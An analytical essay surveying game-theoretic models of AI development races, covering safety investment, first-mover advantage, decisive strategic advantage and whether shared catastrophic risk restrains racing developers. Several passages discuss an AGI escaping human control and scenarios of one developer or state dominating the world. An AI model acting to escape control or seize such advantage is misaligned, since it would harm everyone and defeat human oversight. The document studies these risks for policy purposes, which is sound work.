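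Anthropic is the usual example of a company that has profited from a reputation for being careful. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than its competitors'. An earlier Fortune article, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, said that this focus was helping the company win large business customers. A reputation for safety can therefore attract customers, but this doesn't show that they can tell how thoroughly a company has tested its latest model.

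The risk of exposure may deter some corner-cutting. In the race game of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but one that ignores safety may be found out and lose all its customers. A careless developer twice as fast as a careful rival would win two thirds of the market instead of half. If precautions cost nothing, carelessness would then be the worse choice once the chance of exposure exceeded one in four.

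In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a provider that sells access to a model to competing businesses. One of his examples is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. The mistake hurts the agency, so it will pay for a safer model. Competition between agencies generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The provider may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

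Suppose that customers in the 2013 model insist on a safety level of at least 0.3, and that a developer gains no speed by going lower. Two tied teams would then undercut each other only down to 0.3. At *e* = 1, a leader could choose a safety level of 0.3 plus its lead, up to full safety, without being overtaken. Demand for reliable products makes the race less reckless, but competition still leads tied developers to drop any precautions beyond what customers want.

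Those extra precautions probably include many that would prevent a catastrophe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites recommendation algorithms and addictive content, which spread despite healthy competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular and put off dealing with them. A bad reputation would also come too late to punish a company for a disaster that destroyed the market.

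Customers have even less influence over systems that a developer deploys only internally, and in the last months of a close race to AGI, the system whose safety matters most may be one of these.

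## How much depends on the assumption that the first to arrive wins?

In the 2013 model, the less a follower would gain from coming second, the less testing the leader can do. Some writers think second place is worth almost nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, sets its value at about zero, arguing that the first mover's AI will dominate every field.

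The assumption that the first to arrive wins and the others get nothing could mean that the first company takes the market, or that the first company or state to build AGI can dominate everyone else. The evidence for the economic claim is very different from the evidence for the claim about power.

### How a few months could become decisive

Bostrom calls a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to the relevant chapter of his book, summarises the argument. Leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI development accelerates, the second project could be well into its own takeoff and still be far less capable when the first reaches superintelligence.

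Leopold Aschenbrenner made the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

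Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks the leading country could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, by finding submarines and building far better missile defences. In a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI improves itself faster and faster, he thinks a lead of only months might be decisive.

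His numbers are less alarming for a near-tie than they seem. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a two-month lead would equal about 20 months of ordinary military development. For a two-month lead to match the 20-to-30-year gap in the Gulf War, progress would have to run 120 to 180 times as fast as normal.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine whether better AI can speed up AI research faster than the research gets harder. The answer depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

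Limited computing power might well hold back an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say that if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether it does. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran simulations that held compute and the number of human researchers constant, and 49% of them produced an explosion. The biggest unknown was how quickly AI becomes more efficient at research tasks it can already do.

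### Copying, factories and armies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied sceptically in a contribution to the 2014 guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He also argued that a small group with better technology will do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for its size. He reckoned that a team with a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to do so.

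By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2014. Chan and colleagues note that the leading AI companies are now spending a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave Christiano a different answer. He argued that the leading project can use everything others publish plus its own secret discoveries, so it can pull ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world, as long as it has money and its secrets don't leak. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

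He put the chance that a single project could take over the world at 30% or more, even if AI progress is gradual and only 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution. He thinks a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution would have been enough for a great power to defeat everyone else. At 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is just under four months, so a two-month lead would still be too short.

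Theft could also erase a lead. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), companies' current cybersecurity can't stop states from stealing their models, and a state that expects to fall behind may turn to sabotage. Aschenbrenner also considered security weak, writing in 2024 that China could trivially infiltrate American laboratories and that a stolen automated researcher would let it start its own intelligence explosion. The decisive advantage he describes therefore requires a leader that protects its secrets much better than he thought American companies did.

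There is a more gradual route to dominance that needs no war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an economy in which AI and robots can make more AI and robots. Growth then depends on size, and output at time *t* follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the speed. Take two economies that don't trade, one starting at 60 and the other at 40. By the time the larger has grown tenfold to 600, the smaller has only reached 100, and the larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%.

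Trade changes this, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. A country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world if the countries producing the other three quarters trade with one another. Forethought thinks the United States might get past half, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But it finds the copying objection fairly convincing. American AI would be most valuable when combined with foreign workers, machines and raw materials. If an American system directed workers in a German factory, for example, the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales its own companies badly wanted to make.

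A reader commenting on the online version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* says that leaks would nearly stop in a fast explosion, because the people who could leak or steal the secrets would no longer know them. This is plausible for research done entirely by AI inside a data centre, but much less so for robots and weapons, which other people can take apart.

Military power also takes time to build. Bauschard complains that discussions of an AI race leave out the minerals, factories, energy, engineers and military units needed to turn a better model into military strength. The country ahead in AI may not be the one that can build fastest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster, by saving more or ignoring environmental rules. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom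 Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether such a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. A state with a working deterrent has a lot of bargaining power no matter how far behind it is in AI.

A short lead is most likely to be decisive in hacking, which needs no factories. Chan and colleagues use cyberspace as their example of a modest military lead becoming decisive, but they say digital defences might keep pace because AI speeds those up too. For most other kinds of power, a two-month lead would be decisive only if it came during a very fast takeoff and the leader held it long enough to build something with it.

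### Do customers stay with whoever came first?

Commercial first-mover advantage is easier to study, since AI companies have been releasing competing models for years. ChatGPT gained from being early. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people, found that ChatGPT was the most widely used assistant and that most of those who had made Gemini their main assistant had moved from ChatGPT. But 82% of respondents had used at least two models in the previous six months, and 53% at least three. The sample was more tech-savvy than the general public, which probably inflates these figures.

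Software developers seem even less loyal. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied three model releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many companies' models. Use of each new model jumped, then leveled off within a few weeks, even when its maker had no record of building leading models. Some new models took users from older ones, while others mostly added to total use.

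*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports a larger shift on the same marketplace. Closed models handled about 80% of its traffic between May and September 2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories handled 23%, although their total use had grown. The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies, but the fall is too large for that difference to explain much of it.

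OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market because it attracts developers who want to be able to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that its data leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts, and that businesses with a model built into their systems change models more slowly. Being first therefore brings some advantage, probably a larger one with big corporate customers, but today's market is nowhere near winner-take-all.

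### A race where arriving earlier improves the odds

Gan's takeoff model, which supplied the capability figures earlier, can show how much the first-to-arrive assumption matters. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable, and keeps to that share until the takeoff ends. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

Spending less on research delays the finish by surprisingly little, because compute keeps growing in the meantime. With a research share of *x* percent, the takeoff lasts *T* months, where

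2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

At 50% the takeoff takes 18 months, and at 25% it takes 22.

If nobody causes a catastrophe, every laboratory keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B* for commercial leadership. A laboratory's expected payoff is

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + 3*Bp*).

Here *H* is the industry's cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the takeoff, so the first factor is the chance that everyone survives. The second factor discounts money that arrives later, at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month. The last factor is what the laboratory expects to own, where *p* is its chance of winning the prize.

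That chance depends on arrival dates. For *N* laboratories,

*p*ₙ = e^(−κ*T*ₙ) / (e^(−κ*T*₁) + … + e^(−κ*T*_N)).

The contest sensitivity, κ, sets how much a head start helps a laboratory win. Each month of head start multiplies the laboratory's odds of beating a rival by e^κ. If κ is zero, the winner is random regardless of speed, but as κ becomes very large, the first to arrive almost always wins.

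Gan's baseline value for κ is 0.075, which is far from winner-take-all. A laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. A two-month lead gives it a 37% chance, compared with 33% in an exact tie. κ would have to be 2.2, about thirty times the baseline, for a one-month lead over a single rival to give a 90% chance.

### What a month of delay has to be worth

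Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. It also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard.

Suppose three laboratories are level and one of them considers finishing a month sooner. Doing so would raise its chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. Because the prize is worth 3*B* and the laboratory currently expects to own 2*B*, this raises its expected payoff by 2.5%. Getting its money a month earlier adds 0.25%. But finishing sooner also increases the danger from its own systems by *V*/3, because each laboratory produces a third of the industry's hazard in the baseline. The laboratory therefore keeps speeding up until *V*/3 reaches 2.75%, or *V* reaches 8.25%.

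For any number of laboratories, a racing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to own, which is half in the baseline. The right-hand side is the hurdle, and it has three parts.

| Part of the hurdle | Where it comes from | Baseline, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Money is worth more if it arrives sooner | 0.25 |
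| (*N* − 1)*r* | The laboratory ignores the danger that its speed creates for its rivals | 0.50 |
| κ(*N* − 1)π | Arriving sooner takes some of the rivals' chance of the prize | 7.50 |

If a common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, no laboratory gains on another, and the danger to all of them counts. Only *r* remains in the hurdle, which is therefore 33 times lower.

The 8.25% figure means, for example, that if the chance of catastrophe were 75% and all three laboratories took a month longer, the chance would fall to about 73%. At that rate, a racing laboratory is only just willing to take its own extra month.

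The next table shows Gan's results. The rows with two, four and five laboratories have the same *B*, κ and prize size, and the same total industry danger at any given research share.

| Case | Hurdle, % a month | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive (κ halved) | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
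| Contest twice as decisive (κ doubled) | 15.8 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| No reward for speed (κ = 0) | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five laboratories racing | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Halving the value of a head start reduces the risk nearly as much as the best common rule that delays the finish by no more than a year. Under that rule, the risk is 47%. Going from three laboratories to two has a similar effect. With four or five laboratories, each uses all its compute for research except what is reserved for safety, so adding a fifth can't make the others go faster.

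The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on what is changed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each laboratory instead began by taking into account all the danger it causes, while the contest continued, the risk would fall to 33%. Removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the total improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

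The order of arrival matters because the reward for being early and a laboratory's disregard for the harm it does multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of that harm will accept three times as much danger for the same gain in its odds of winning. Even a modest reward for being early can therefore cause a very fast race.

### How far to trust the calibration

The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, not from an estimate by Gan. It appears there in a worked example, along with the 18-month takeoff and the three companies. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and how hard AI is to align, and it offers the numbers "for the sake of example".

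Gan's estimate of the benefit of delay comes from the same example, in which a strict safety regime cuts the risk from 75% to about 40%. He used that drop to work out how much safety researchers learn in a month. If the regime had cut the risk only to 50%, no value of κ would have produced the race he describes.

Gan didn't measure κ either. He assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then calculated the κ that would produce that share. In the model, *V* at that share is 8.25% a month, of which discounting and ignored harm account for 0.75%. The contest must therefore account for the other 7.5%, regardless of how real markets behave.

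The assumed race fixes only the product of κ and π. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, κ would have to be 0.15, and a year's head start would multiply a laboratory's odds by six. If the prize were three quarters, κ would be 0.05 and the odds would not quite double. All three combinations produce the same 18-month race with the same 75% risk, so matching that race doesn't establish that real contests are as decisive as the baseline assumes.

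Another, simpler explanation for fast racing is that companies think the danger is lower. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed, the average share attributed to the contest falls from 65% to 44%. Below about 12%, laboratories in the model would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest, simply because they want their money sooner and ignore the harm to one another.

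Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. He reasonably argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. But in this model, a company whose leaders put the risk at 5 to 10% would race even if the first to arrive won nothing. An outsider who sees companies racing therefore can't tell whether they are chasing a decisive prize or just aren't very worried.

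Gan's contest is also much milder than a contest for decisive strategic advantage. At κ = 0.075, a three-month lead over a single rival gives the leader only a 56% chance of the prize, even though the rival has about half the leader's capability. Someone who believes Aschenbrenner would want a far higher κ, but that would make little difference to the result, because doubling κ already pushes research to its limit.

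The laboratories in the model can't cut safety research below 5% or react when a rival pulls ahead. The model is therefore better evidence about how fast developers would go than about whether they would skip tests in the last weeks of a near-tie.

### What better evidence could settle

Market data could at least give a rough estimate of κ for today's products. A researcher would need to know how a company's chance of still leading the market after rivals release something equally good depends on its head start. Data on contracts with large businesses would be the most useful, since OpenRouter's data leaves them out.

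Delays for safety, such as Anthropic's with Mythos, would be especially useful cases to study. Under Gan's baseline, finishing four months late against one equal rival would cut a laboratory's chance of the prize from 50% to 43%. If customers come back within weeks of a delayed release, the actual loss is smaller than this and companies have less commercial reason to hurry. If customers sign long contracts elsewhere and stay there, the loss could be much larger. Neither result would be strong evidence about a takeoff, when a company might gain more from using its best model privately than from selling it.

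Military history can't easily settle whether the first to arrive would dominate the others. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did, and didn't take over the world. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's guide, one reader argued that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived enormous losses to Germany. A long lead doesn't always bring domination, but in this case America may have chosen not to use its lead.

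More useful evidence would come from inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want to know how the companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help to estimate *r*. Tadepalli wants better data on efficiency. If these data showed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, a two-month lead would be unlikely to turn into decades of progress through software alone. It would also help to know how long an advantage in hacking lasts once defenders have similar tools, and how long an AI-designed weapon takes to reach an army.

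But developers and governments act on what they expect. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn about an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. Likewise, κ affects a laboratory's choices through what its leaders believe a head start is worth. Evidence that short leads fade would slow the race only if those leaders believed it before a takeoff began.

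## Does a catastrophe that would hit everyone restrain the racers?

An AGI that escaped control could ruin everyone, including its developer. Economists disagree about whether this danger can restrain a race the way the prospect of mutual destruction discouraged each side from starting a nuclear war during the Cold War. Some find that it can if the danger is large enough, while another finds that its size makes no difference.

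### A danger large enough to make both hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and get *A*, while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country builds it with probability *x*, which is below a half. Acceleration by either country imposes an expected harm *c* on both, from misuse, loss of control or war.

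Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 0 and *x* is 0.2. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a smaller and a larger danger.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if *c* = 20 | Payoff if *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 50 | 50 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 60 | 40 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | 0 | −20 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 30 | 10 |

When *c* is 20, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer 50 each to 30 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the same trap that caught the two laboratories in the opening example. When *c* is 40, accelerating alone no longer pays, so two countries that are both holding back have no reason to stop. In general, mutual restraint is stable if

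*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. Here the danger has to outweigh a gain of 30, rather than the whole first-mover advantage of 100. In a near-tie where acceleration almost settles who wins, *x* is close to zero and the danger has to outweigh half the advantage.

Only the extra harm from accelerating counts towards *c*. If AGI were almost as dangerous at the baseline pace as at the accelerated one, *c* would be small, and even the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone would do little to restrain the race.

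The bad outcome also remains possible however large *c* is. If the rival accelerates, a country suffers *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels out and accelerating is better by 30. Two countries that expect each other to accelerate will therefore both do so.

A worse disaster does reduce how much a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. Holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival will accelerate is below 1 − 30/*c*. That limit rises from 25% when *c* is 40 to 90% when *c* is 300. If the disaster is bad enough, a country should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably accelerate.

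Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries profit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns 2 more in each round before AGI arrives, which is nine rounds on average. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable only if *c* exceeds 48, rather than 30.

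Countries that can react to each other may do better by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. The threat works when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries earn more in the meantime by holding back together than by accelerating together. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later round in which to punish a country that accelerates.

Others also see a problem of trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states that put survival first and believe superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should prefer cooperating to racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a game between the United States and China could create conditions for cooperation.

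### How the disaster cancels out

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which builds on research about when firms adopt new technology. In a 1985 paper, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied two firms that each want to wait for a better moment but also want to move first. The fear of being second makes the first adoption happen earlier, to the point where leading is worth no more than following.

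In Tan's version, the technology is AGI and a failure hurts both players. The value of AGI, *V*, changes unpredictably over time. Deploying it costs *I*, and it works safely with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of the value and the leader gets the rest. If it isn't, each player loses *D*. Their expected payoffs are

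leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both. Setting the payoffs equal therefore removes it, which leaves (1 − *S*)*πV* − *I* = *SπV*. A player will deploy, to avoid being second, once *V* reaches

*V*ₚ = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

For deployment to be worth its risk, the leader's payoff has to be above zero, which requires *V* to exceed

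*V*ₛ = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*].

Tan calls the values between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players deploy there despite expecting to lose by it.

Take *I* = 1, *D* = 20, an even chance of success and no share for the follower. Players deploy once the value reaches 2, although deployment isn't worth its risk until the value reaches 22. At a value of 10, deploying gives 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 and letting the rival deploy gives −10, so a player that is sure its rival is about to deploy will deploy first.

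If the disaster were ten times as bad, those payoffs would be −96 and −100. Deploying would still be better by 4, and players would still deploy once *V* reached 2, but deployment wouldn't be worth its risk until *V* reached 202. Firms in the crowded industry that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model also race at an expected loss.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the condition for *V*ₚ to be below *V*ₛ:

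*D* > *IS* / [(1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)].

If the follower gets nothing, any possible disaster is enough. Tan's paper states a different condition, which doesn't follow from its thresholds, and makes a sign error in the proof that the gap grows with *D*. Neither error changes the thresholds.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from striking first can avoid the war. In the example, waiting would then be worth 0 instead of −10, and a first strike would be worthwhile only at a value of 22 or more. That threshold rises with *D*, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

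Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightened everyone, wouldn't slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. This is right if the accident only convinces people that a catastrophe would be worse than they expected. But it could also convince them that AGI is less likely to work safely. If their estimate of *π* fell from 50% to 10%, they would wait until the value reached 10 instead of 2.

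When the follower gets nothing, only low odds of success and the cost *I* hold players back. A developer may already have spent most of that money by the time its system is ready. The remaining cost would then be small, so the developer would deploy at a low value.

### Sharing the prize or charging the leader

Someone choosing for both players would count both players' losses from the disaster and wait until *V* reached [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*, which is 42 in the example. Even a leader that waited until it expected to gain would deploy too early, at 22, because it would ignore its rival's loss.

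Giving the follower a larger share makes second place less frightening. The next table keeps the other numbers in the example the same.

| Follower's share | Players deploy from | Worth the risk to the leader from |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 22 |
| 25% | 4 | 29.3 |
| 40% | 10 | 36.7 |
| 45% | 20 | 40 |
| 47.6% | 42 | 42 |

The gap closes when the follower's share reaches (1 − *π*)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*], which here is 10/21. Both thresholds are then 42, the best value for the two players together. Modest sharing also makes the players wait longer, but the gap widens as the share rises to about 36%, because a leader with less to gain needs a larger *V* to justify the risk. When the loss from the disaster is very large compared with *I*, only a nearly equal split closes the gap.

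Tan's other remedy is to charge only the leader for a failure. The follower doesn't pay this charge, so it doesn't cancel out. If the follower gets no share, a charge of *K* raises the deployment threshold to [*I* + (1 − *π*)*K*]/*π*. The threshold reaches 42 when *K* is 40, which is twice *D*.

Nobody could collect that money after an extinction, so Tan would make developers deposit it beforehand and forfeit it if they deployed without a safety certificate. He accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help, since a charge of 5 would raise the threshold from 2 to 7. In his formula, however, developers lose the money only when the AGI fails. If they lost it whenever they deployed without a certificate, as he proposes, a deposit of 20 would be enough to deter an uncertified deployment below 42.

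### Slowing down until safety catches up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The danger depends on how far capability exceeds the safety threshold, which is the highest capability that carries no risk. Safety research raises this threshold at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the speed at which a racing firm gains capability.

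There is no hazard while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is, and a pause doesn't remove the hazard until safety research catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit is proportional to

e^(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability),

where *α* is larger than *β*. A firm therefore gains when both advance equally, but gains more when it advances alone.

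Firms following the racing strategy always go at full speed. What they do under the pacing strategy depends on where they stand.

| Position | Pacing strategy |
|---|---|
| Tied below the safety threshold | Both race up to it |
| Tied at the threshold | Both advance at the speed of safety research |
| Tied a little above it | Both pause until safety research catches up |
| Tied far above it | Both race |
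| One firm ahead | The follower races to catch up. The leader slows or pauses to let it, sometimes after a further sprint, or races on if waiting would cost too much |

A leader at the threshold can let its rival catch up without adding any danger, because the hazard depends only on the leader's capability. Once they are level, both can slow down without either being behind.

Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. These numbers, like the 30% discount rate used below, are invented. Profits grow at 20% a year if both firms race and at 10% if both pace. Racing together therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 10% a year.

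A firm that slows down alone gives up more. It loses half of its own 40% and gets nothing back, because its rival is still racing. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 20% a year. These two comparisons give the model's cutoffs.

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 10% a year | Racing. Tied firms at the threshold can't sustain pacing |
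| Between the cutoffs | 10% to 20% a year | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

If the hazard grows as firms move further beyond the threshold, the cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

Below the lower cutoff, either firm can do better by abandoning joint pacing and racing forever. Whatever its rival does, it will face no more danger than if both raced, and its profits will be at least as high. A threat to race forever if the other firm speeds up can sustain pacing in the middle region, but not below the lower cutoff.

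At a hazard of 15% a year, both firms would rather pace. For two tied firms at the threshold, pacing forever is worth five years of current profit and racing forever is worth four. Now suppose one firm is at the threshold with a three-month lead. If it slows to the speed of safety research, the follower needs six months to catch up. The leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do next:

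- If the follower will then pace too, slowing down is worth 4.77 years of profit.
- If the follower will keep racing, slowing down is worth 3.91.
- Racing from the start is worth 4.

With these numbers, a leader would give up up to 18 months of lead to a follower it trusted. Beyond that, it would lose too much by waiting. Unlike in the 2013 model, a near-tie can make restraint easier here, because a leader loses little by giving up a short lead.

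If the hazard stays constant at the same 15%, tied firms above the threshold would pause only if safety research could catch up within about a year. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, because they would face the hazard throughout the pause and also earn less.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume the opposite, that only further development is dangerous and stopping removes the risk immediately. That fits a disaster caused by creating a more capable system, while the assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* fits one caused by running an existing system. The second kind of disaster seems at least as likely for a company using its best model internally.

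A 10% annual chance of catastrophe is a lot for firms to ignore, and the cutoff is that high partly because a disaster costs these firms only their future profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

The cutoffs also depend on how much the firms gain at each other's expense. If a firm's progress lowered its rival's profit at 38% a year instead of 20%, racing together would bring almost no growth, and pacing would be better for both at any hazard above 1% a year. But racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 20% a year, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose as much as before.

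Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which favours pacing, but it may not end the race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can still be an equilibrium when safety research is almost as fast as AI development. Firms then face little danger for a long time after they start racing.

### Is somebody bound to deploy?

The disaster drops out of a player's decision whenever the player faces the same risk whatever it chooses. For Abraham and colleagues, this happens only if the rival accelerates. In Tan's game it always happens, because the follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys immediately, with the same chance of failure. Tan presents this contrast as the difference between a race that hasn't begun and one already under way, in which a player can take its rival's acceleration for granted.

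The assumption matters a great deal. In Tan's example at a value of 10, deploying gives −6 and letting the rival deploy gives −10. But if a player holds back, its rival might also wait until the chance of success is 80%, then deploy and take the whole prize. The player that held back would get nothing from the AGI, but its expected loss from disaster would be only 4, which is better than the −6 from deploying now.

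Holding back is therefore better if the chance that the rival deploys immediately is below one in three. If the disaster is ten times as bad, that threshold rises to 93%. The size of the disaster thus affects the choice unless a player is certain that somebody will deploy now.

Without a competitor, the rival would wait to deploy until the value reached 22. Tan expects a leader to wait in this way if monitoring shows that nobody else can deploy soon. At a value of 10, each player would deploy only because it expected the other to.

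That expectation is more reasonable in a crowded race. If a developer has five rivals and each has an independent 20% chance of deploying now, the chance that at least one will is 67%. At that probability, holding back would be the worse choice in the original example, but not with the larger disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens if each firm suspects that its rival is the type that never stops. They focus on the case where each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did too. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms could either stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, two firms that would both like to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

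They also quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause provided every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer it, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. This sounds more like a lack of trust than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would want to race even if the others stopped. But an executive risks little by supporting a pause that he doesn't expect to happen.

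American developers may be too sure that China won't wait. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Tan's reasoning would then lead the United States to deploy early against a rival that might have held back.

His game best fits the last days of a near-tie, when several developers have finished systems and at least one is clearly about to deploy. It fits less well months earlier, when each developer can still affect what the others expect.

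### When rivals disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and list this as a limitation. Suppose instead that one country in their game puts *c* at 300 and the other puts it at 20. The less worried country will accelerate whatever the other does. The more worried one will expect this and accelerate too, despite its much greater fear, because it would suffer the disaster either way.

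Two equally worried countries can also end up racing. If both put *c* at 40, but each thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other puts it at 20, both will accelerate. To avoid this, they need to agree about the danger and know that they agree. Abraham and colleagues therefore want countries to share information and verify each other's commitments.

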